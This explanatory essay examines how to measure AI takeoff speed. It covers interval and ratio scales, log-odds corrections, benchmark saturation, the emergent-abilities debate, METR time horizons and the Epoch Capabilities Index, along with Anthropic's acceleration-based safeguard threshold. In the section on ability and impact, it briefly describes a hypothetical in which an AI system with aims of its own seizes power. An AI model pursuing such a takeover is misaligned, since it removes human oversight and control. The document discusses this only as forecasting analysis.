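# Choosing the capability measure used to judge the speed of AI takeoff

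## What takeoff speed measures and why the vertical axis matters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period will last. Almost anyone would call a month fast and fifty years slow. Tom Davidson, who worked on the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear warnings and the point of no return, and little time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also gives the technology less time to spread, so a single company or state is more likely to end up far ahead.

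A claim about takeoff speed needs a quantity, a start point, an end point and a unit of time. Davidson's main version measures the calendar years it takes AI to go from being able to readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by what people earn from doing it. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he gave a takeoff of under one year a probability of about 25%, and one of under three years about 50%, assuming that AI reaches the end point by 2100. When he measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead, the probabilities fell to about 10% and 30%, although his underlying forecast was the same. He expects AI to automate AI research before most other work, so a measurement that begins at 20% of tasks in the whole economy starts later, when progress is already fast.

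Measuring takeoff speed also requires a rule for dating each system. Charts of AI progress usually use the public release date, so if a company holds back a finished model for six months, the model's point moves six months to the right even though the model is the same.

The choice of capability measure can affect when an AI company must add safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a published policy that sets thresholds for adding them. One threshold is met if overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's own contribution is the plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Her evidence is an investigation by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. (Cotra works at METR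 but took no part in the investigation.) The investigators found that progress at Anthropic between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months. That figure is based on an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on the index to check the figure, and they need to know whether a one-point gain meant the same thing in 2026 as in 2024.

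The size of the speedup depends on which quantity is measured. By Cotra's rough arithmetic, if AI doubles the pace of overall capabilities progress, it must speed up algorithmic improvement by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3, because capabilities also depend on computing power, whose growth has not sped up to match. The labour of Anthropic's researchers must have sped up even more, perhaps tenfold. All of these numbers describe one company in one year.

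### Order, gaps and zeros

The type of scale on an axis determines which comparisons its numbers support, as temperature shows. A person who dips a hand into three bowls of water can rank them as cold, warm and hot. This ranking is an ordinal scale, which shows the order but not whether the step from cold to warm is bigger than the step from warm to hot. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which the gap from 10 to 20 degrees equals the gap from 20 to 30. But water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water rather than the lowest possible temperature. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero. In kelvin, the two temperatures are 293 and 283, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

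Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but equal gaps stay equal. A monotonic transformation need only preserve the order of the values, so it can stretch or shrink the gaps between them in any way. Ordinal data contain only that order, so they cannot support any conclusion that such a transformation would change.

Most claims about AI progress are of that kind. "Model A is better than model B" needs only order. "Progress is slowing" compares this year's gap with last year's, as does "twice as fast" in Anthropic's threshold, so both need an interval scale. "Twice as capable" compares the values themselves and needs a true zero, so somebody has to define zero capability. "Exponential" usually means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, which also needs a true zero. On an interval scale, one can establish at most that the yearly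 gains are growing by a constant factor.

### One trend, three plots

The logistic curve is the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^-x). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which makes it convenient for converting ability into a success rate. Here x is the test-taker's ability minus the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, x is 0 and the test-taker succeeds half the time. The success rate rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit and to 88% when the gap is two units, but it never reaches 100%.

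Suppose the hidden ability of the best AI system rises by one unit a year, from -3 to 3, and every question on some test has a difficulty of 0.

| Year | Hidden ability (x) | Test score, 1/(1+e^-x) | e^x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | -2 | 12% | 0.14 |
| 2 | -1 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 20.1 |

Ability forms a straight line when plotted directly. The test score rises by 7 points, then 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. A journalist who had only the scores could report in year 3 that AI was accelerating and in year 6 that it had stalled. The values in the last column grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year, and the final increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

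The last column gives the odds of success, a legitimate measure that bookmakers have used for centuries. A score of 95% means 19 right answers for every wrong one. All three columns put the seven years in the same order, so evidence about order alone cannot show which one to use. In the example, the straight line is true by stipulation, but with real AI systems nobody can see the hidden column.

Two of the best-known charts in the field differ in this way. On the ECI, recent progress at the frontier looks close to a straight line. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, and on a linear axis it curves steeply upward. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. Yet the two charts cover much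 the same models, and according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, if models gained 15 points a year, their ECI scores would rise in a straight line while their time horizon multiplied by eight every year. On a logarithmic axis, which people often use for METR's chart, the time horizon would also rise in a straight line.

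The conversion from ECI points to time horizon is reliable only within the range of scores it came from. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 and a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). At 5 points per doubling, those 24 extra points would bring the horizon to about 64 hours, four times the 16 hours above which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

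In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated this way with horizons that OpenAI and Google had reported from real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. His title overstates what this comparison shows, because horizons on messy in-house work and on self-contained test tasks measure different things, and a model may well be improving quickly on one and slowly on the other. The in-house figures are still more relevant to how soon AI will do a researcher's job.

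### Does any measure have true units?

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, but on METR's tasks the same multiple can represent different gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

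Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, drew a far more general conclusion in August 2026, that no present measure gives a true interval scale of AI capability. He argues that a score must track what the test measures, which must in turn track what people care about. Even when both links are loose, scores still preserve order. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful only if both links are nearly exact, and nobody would call the first person 50% better at maths. Lewis sees the same problem in time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to the horizon, that one version change would have added more capability than all the field's progress up to Opus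 4.5. Lewis thinks this counts against the axis, though he allows that intuition might be wrong here, since human eyes and ears also compress large differences.

A milder view is that some units are natural enough to use. The share of questions a model solves depends on which questions the designers happened to include, whereas hours of work, dollars of profit and the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer would mean something even if no benchmarks existed.

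In practice the two views are usually compatible. "Time horizons on METR's tasks doubled" is a valid statement about hours on a particular set of tasks, and someone who cares about those hours doesn't need Lewis's second hop. His objection applies when the speaker drops the unit and says that AI has become twice as capable. A warped axis can also be useful for forecasting. If a trend on an index has held for years, it may well predict next year's reading on that index, whatever its points represent. The measurement problem may also be temporary. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and it took a long exchange between theory and measurement to produce a temperature scale that did not depend on the liquid. Lewis raises this precedent himself, but he also notes that AI has few fixed points to calibrate against, and none like the freezing and boiling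 points of water.

### Ability, impact and the choice of axis

Even a perfect scale of ability would not measure AI's effect on the world. Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world, such as adding about $5 trillion a year to global output, to a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution. The share of tasks that AI *could* readily automate is a measure of capabilities, while the share it does automate is a measure of impact.

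AI's capabilities can grow faster than its impact, or more slowly. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. If the systems reliably did what people intended, he expected deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because of regulation, caution and firms' usual slowness to adopt new tools. He also described the opposite case, in which rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with aims of its own seizes power. Economic output would show nothing unusual until then, and the whole impact would arrive at once.

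The candidate measures fall along the same line, from what goes into AI to what comes out. Training compute is an input, and so is effective compute, which adds the gain from better algorithms. Benchmark scores, combined indices, time horizons and pretraining loss (a language model's average error in predicting text it has not seen) describe abilities. Economic value, research output and strategic power are effects. Total AI labour, the work that all running copies can do together, lies between abilities and effects because it depends on both how good each copy is and how many copies the available chips can run. The measures with the cleanest units tend to be near the ends of the line. Arithmetic operations and dollars both have a true zero, but the same amount of compute may yield more or less ability, and dollar value depends on much besides AI.

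Someone choosing a measure, or judging a claim that rests on one, does best to start with the question, before looking at any chart. "Will governments get a year's warning?" and "Is research at this company speeding up?" need different axes. The next step is to choose a quantity that bears on the question, then check its scale and the range over which it still separates one system from another. It then makes sense to mark human level on the axis, because without that mark a curve can show progress but not takeoff. Any bend in the curve then needs to be tested to see whether it comes from the AI systems or from how people measured them. The relation to danger comes last because it depends on all the earlier steps.

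Anthropic's claim illustrates these steps. It concerns whether the company has crossed a threshold in its own policy, and the policy defines that threshold in terms of overall progress in capabilities. The company's internal index can measure that progress only to the extent that equal gaps on the index represent equal gaps in capability. Epoch AI intends the public ECI to be linear in this sense, but its zero and unit are conventions, and no point on it marks human level by definition, so a doubled slope does not show how far there is to go. The doubling is itself a bend in the curve, but outsiders can do little to test its cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The threshold also concerns the pace of progress rather than danger, so a company could cross it with systems that are still harmless or fall short of it with dangerous ones.

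## Reading benchmark scores: ceilings, floors and scoring rules

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. The score is usually the percentage a model gets right, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. These limits are why steady progress produced an S-shaped test score in the seven-year example. Near the bottom, a model can improve a great deal and still fail almost every question (a floor effect). Near the top, it can improve just as much and gain only a point or two, because it already answers most questions correctly (a ceiling effect). In between, many questions are just beyond the model's ability, so a modest improvement lets it answer many more of them correctly.

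Real benchmark scores follow a similar curve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results for about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of training compute. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, with an adjustable floor and ceiling, fitted the best scores about as well as more flexible curves did. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models also matched the next generation. On hard maths problems, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

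### Undoing the curve with log-odds

The usual remedy is to convert the score into log-odds. If p is the share of questions a model gets right, its log-odds are ln(p/(1-p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This inverts the logistic curve, so it turns a success rate into the gap between ability and difficulty that would produce it. A score of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 95% becomes 2.94 and 99% becomes 4.60. A rise from 50% to 60% therefore adds 0.41 units, while a rise from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, about four times as much, although it is less than half as large in percentage points. This makes sense to someone checking the model's work, because the first rise reduces the wrong answers in a hundred from 50 to 40, and the second reduces them from 5 to 1.

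The conversion recovers ability exactly only if every question is sound, guessing earns no points and all the questions are equally hard. No real benchmark meets all three conditions.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to genetics, shows how faulty questions distort scores. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. If models always lose the mark on a faulty question, one that can answer 95% of the sound questions scores 88.8%, and one that can answer 99% scores 92.6%. The two models' abilities are 1.65 units apart in log-odds, but their published scores are only 0.45 apart. Dividing each score by 0.935 removes the distortion in principle,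 but near the ceiling the result is sensitive to the estimated share of faulty questions. If that estimate were 7% instead of 6.5%, the better model's corrected score would be 99.5% instead of 99%, which adds nearly 0.8 units to its estimated ability.

Guessing distorts scores at the low end. MMLU offers four options per question, so a model that picks blindly scores 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1-k)/4. On this assumption, a rise from 26% to 30% means k has grown fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.7%, while the log-odds of the raw score rise by only 0.2. Luck can also produce a 4-point rise, since a score of 26% on a 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 points. The formula is also rough, because a model that can rule out one wrong option does better than blind guessing without knowing the answer.

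An uneven mix of difficulty is harder to correct for. Suppose half the questions on a test have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 6, while ability rises steadily from 0 to 6 over six years. After the scores are converted to log-odds, the yearly gains are 0.56, 0.33, 0.20, 0.20, 0.33 and 0.56. The shortage of medium-hard questions makes steady progress look as if it slowed to about a third of its initial pace and then recovered. Correcting for this requires an estimate of each question's difficulty, which researchers can get from item response theory when they combine many benchmarks into one index.

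### All-or-nothing scoring

The scoring rule can bend a curve even more sharply. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and it earns credit only if all 20 are right. The model then succeeds with probability p^20.

| Success on each step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
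| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 70% to 80%, its score on whole tasks barely changes. A rise from 90% to 99% takes that score from 12% to 82%. A small test exaggerates the contrast. At 80% per step, the model has a better than even chance of scoring exactly zero on 50 such tasks, so a chart would probably show no ability and then a sudden jump.

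Real steps are not independent. Models sometimes catch an early mistake and repair it, and their errors tend to cluster in the harder tasks. Both effects raise the success rate above p^20 and make the curve gentler. The jump in the right-hand column still reflects a real difference in usefulness, because a company that needs a working program gets little from a model that completes 18 steps out of 20.

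### The dispute over emergent abilities

This calculation became central to an argument about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collected published results and plotted performance against training compute. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2×10^22 arithmetic operations of training, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose similarly at 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 operations did no better than guessing,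 while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. If useful abilities could arrive this way, so could dangerous ones, and developers might see no sign of them in the previous model.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps. On six of the tasks, they measured the probability that models assigned to the correct answer and found that it improved even in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought scoring was only part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a series of correct steps.

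A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. They assumed that a model's average error in predicting a token (a word or a fragment of one) falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(-(N/c)^α). The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly that chance raised to the power L, as in the 20-step task. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L times the chance of getting one wrong, which falls smoothly as N grows.

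"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance can come from the scoring rule. It used four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers jumped as models got larger. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers.

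The same paper looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, exact string match and choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for over 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. The rescoring of LaMDA is better evidence, because several of its jumps vanished when Schaeffer and his co-authors replaced multiple-choice marking with the Brier score. For a two-way choice, that score is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right answer. They also produced jumps in image models, which nobody had thought of as emergent. One family of networks got steadily better at rebuilding compressed photographs, but seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when they counted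 only photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error. They concluded that some reported jumps came from the analysis and that others might be real.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth substitute would be valuable if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also pointed to a task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, on which even the smooth measure had a large kink. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that Schaeffer and his co-authors had not explained how to tell in advance which metrics would jump or when, so to her the abilities remained unpredictable.

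Later experiments supported parts of both positions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, rescored 56 language models with a continuous measure based on the probability each gave to the correct option. The jump on a Persian question-answering task disappeared, but scores on MMLU and a set of arithmetic questions still jumped. Arithmetic had been Schaeffer's main example, though his test had the models write out their answers, while this one had them choose between options. When Wu and Lo sorted the questions by difficulty, they found opposite trends. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, dipped and then kept rising, while performance on hard questions first fell and then rose. One hard MMLU question asks where heat *doesn't* flow, and small models tended to miss the negation, giving the correct option the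 lowest probability of the four. Among smaller models the two trends roughly cancelled out, which partly explains why the average looked flat until performance on the easy questions turned upward again.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, showed that accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks depends on how much probability a model gives to the listed wrong options as well as to the right one. To forecast a model's accuracy, one must therefore predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, even when the probability of the right one follows a smooth trend.

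In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and tested them on additions longer than any in their training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learnt the general method and one that had not. The share that had learnt it rose gradually with size, but a chart with only one model at each size shows a jump wherever a failure is followed by a success. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so in this case all-or-nothing scoring alone could not explain the jump.

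Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual models through training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny and then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, but on average earlier in larger models. It coincided with a change in attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the network draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version from just before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but the largest model studied had only 410 million parameters, and nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier system to check whether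 it behaves the same way.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also partly meets Wei's request for a smooth measure that predicts the sharp one. The study recorded how well models predicted each next token in solutions written by experts. Records taken early in a training run forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

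Scoring rules do not explain every jump in accuracy, but a jump in accuracy is not enough to show that the model itself changed suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists checks worth asking for: replacing exact match with a continuous score, separating the questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking for an internal measure that changes before accuracy jumps. Even a jump that passes these checks is weak evidence about takeoff, because a model's overall ability can still rise smoothly if it acquires thousands of skills suddenly but at different times.

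### How fast tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested 60 text benchmarks for saturation. For each one, they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error expected from a limited number of questions. They found that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

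The exact count depends on their settings. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes small gaps between models look like noise. When they changed such settings, most benchmarks moved to a different category, usually a neighbouring one, but the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same. Their index also measures how close the top scores are to each other, not how high they are, so it can count a test as saturated when the top five models all have similar, mediocre scores.

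About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to tell whether secrecy helps. Benchmarks with more questions lasted better, as did those written by experts.

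Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores can rise toward the ceiling, even on a deliberately hard test. It was released in early 2025 with questions from chemistry to law. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in the paper that introduced it, while Lee gives 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini at release. According to Lee, Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% by April 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

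Starting from the 8% figure, the score rose by about 2.4 points a month until April 2026 and by about 4.2 a month afterwards, so progress seems to have sped up by some 70%. In log-odds, the speedup is only about 20%. The tools may account for some or all of that 20%, since extra help raises a score without changing the model.

SWE-bench Verified lost its usefulness for different reasons. It asks models to fix real software bugs and runs automatic tests on the result, and for a time it was among the best-known measures of coding ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected working solutions, which lowers scores, and models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises them. Akhtar and colleagues cite the case as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than by a limit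 on ability.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but spread over 9.1 points on a test of graduate-level science. The wider spread in science doesn't prove that the models differed in coding, since the two tests measure different skills and most of the scores came from the models' developers.

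*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives better evidence that a ceiling can hide real differences. The researchers used only problems that the models had solved, so every model had a perfect score, and had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to judge which system was more capable. These judgements predicted performance on harder problems with an error 5.3 times smaller than predictions from the saturated scores. However, judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. This matters for takeoff because the method can fail just when AI starts to improve in a new way.

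### Why a mixed set of tasks has no natural unit

Even a new test with no faulty questions would reflect its designers' choice of what to include. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 hard maths problems, so a model whose score rises from 30% to 50% has solved 60 more of them. The cause might be a new training method that made the model better across mathematics, or a single technique that happened to work on 60 similar problems. In the second case, if only ten of the 300 problems had been of that kind, the same model would have gained about 3 points instead of 20. Nothing about mathematics determines how many problems of each kind belong on the test, so the designers' choices affect how much a given improvement raises the score. Converting scores to log-odds doesn't fix this, because log-odds are calculated from the same count of solved problems.

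Schools and employers can do a passable job of sorting people by exam percentages because, among people, exam results correlate with many other abilities. A student who can solve hard maths problems can usually also follow instructions, notice an absurd result and learn a new method. With an AI system, evaluators have to show that link separately for each kind of work.

Even the ranking of two systems can be doubtful. Suppose one system solves 60% of the easier FrontierMath problems and 5% of the hardest tier, while another solves 40% and 20%. Which is better at mathematics depends on how much weight each tier gets. If one system leads in every tier by more than the margin of error, the scores do support a ranking. Scores can also establish a milestone, such as the first time a system solves a particular problem or passes a stated mark under fixed conditions. Dating a milestone requires no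 assumption about the size of the gaps on either side of it.

A score of 50% on FrontierMath does not mean AI is halfway to automating mathematics, and two 10-point gains in successive years do not show a steady pace. The exception is a test whose tasks are a fair sample of some defined body of work, such as all the bug reports a company received last year. On that test, a score of 50% means AI can solve half the reports, and a 10-point gain means the same number of extra reports anywhere on the scale. Solving half the reports still doesn't mean doing half the work, because the unsolved half may contain most of the difficult work.

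## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Because benchmarks saturate, no single one can measure AI progress throughout a takeoff. But if some models take both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, so every model can be placed on the same scale. Item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, is a statistical method for doing this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a version of it to AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated form of that work.

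### Joining the tests

The method gives each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. It predicts that the model's score will be

score(m, b) = 1/(1 + e^(-α_b(C_m - D_b)))

This is the logistic curve with an added slope, which sets how quickly the score changes around the point where capability equals difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can answer one of them needs only a little more capability to answer most of them. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

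Two models can be compared even if they have not taken the same test. Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is one unit above that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, two units above its difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, one unit below its difficulty. The hard test is therefore three units harder than the easy one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so it is one unit above the hard test, four above the easy test and three above model A.

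Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error, with a small penalty on large values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

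Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public ECI instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points.

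Standard item response theory uses answers to individual questions. These are unavailable for many AI benchmarks, so the index treats each benchmark's average score as a single result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding information.

### What a point is worth: the comparison with Elo

Chess ratings rest on almost the same equation. In the Elo system, a player with rating R_A who meets an opponent with rating R_B has an expected score of

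E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. This is the logistic curve written with powers of 10, and one unit on the logistic scale equals about 174 Elo points. Chess puzzles can have Elo ratings too, and a model taking a benchmark is much like a player working through puzzles of known difficulty.

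A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8 against any opponent. The effect of a gain in ECI points varies by benchmark because benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. An index built only from benchmarks with equal slopes would avoid this problem, but its points would still measure success at answering benchmark questions. This limitation matters less for Elo ratings in chess, because being good at chess more or less means winning games.

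### A straight line and its exponential twin

Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year from 2023 among models that set a new record when they came out (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Each year's gain was roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 ECI points. A straight line fits the rise well, although the pace may have increased from 2024. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse results from before 2023, their estimate fell to 0.42 units a year.

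To give the units a more concrete meaning, they compared capability with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R², the share of the variation in log horizon that the line accounts for, was 0.85. With the horizon in minutes, the line is

horizon = exp(3.69C - 4.58)

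A year's progress adds 0.55 to C, so it multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The 4.58 cancels out, which means the factor is the same wherever the year starts. Here is what the formula gives for a frontier that starts at GPT-4's level and improves at exactly the average rate:

| Year | Capability (C) | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
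| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

A factor of 7.6 a year means a doubling about every four months. (Ho and colleagues give five months in their main text and four in a footnote, and the arithmetic supports the footnote.)

The fit is reasonable evidence that the two measures track something in common. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that METR's tasks were not among the index's inputs at launch, so the agreement isn't circular. But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will correlate. A fairer test is whether the index predicts horizons better than a single benchmark does, and it usually does. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data to check was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

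The conversion also magnifies errors, so a mistake of 0.1 units in capability changes the predicted horizon by about 45%. For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, while METR's own figure is 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is close enough for most purposes. Extrapolation is much riskier, because three years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 150 at the low end of the interval for annual growth and by about 1,700 at the high end.

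### Where the equal gaps come from

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the assumed logistic curve, rather than the data, makes these gaps equal. Under that curve, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark is three times the gain of a rise from 50% to 60%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would make the two rises equal. Ho and colleagues found that this alternative fitted the scores just as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve of any shape, the results would support little more than a ranking.

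Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem because the long-term rise in scores looks much the same under any sensible curve, although the gap between two neighbouring models can change. He also found that replacing each ECI score with the model's rank barely alters the chart, as the two have a correlation of about 0.97. This offers limited reassurance because rank is a bad measure of progress, since a company could double its apparent speed by releasing twice as many small updates.

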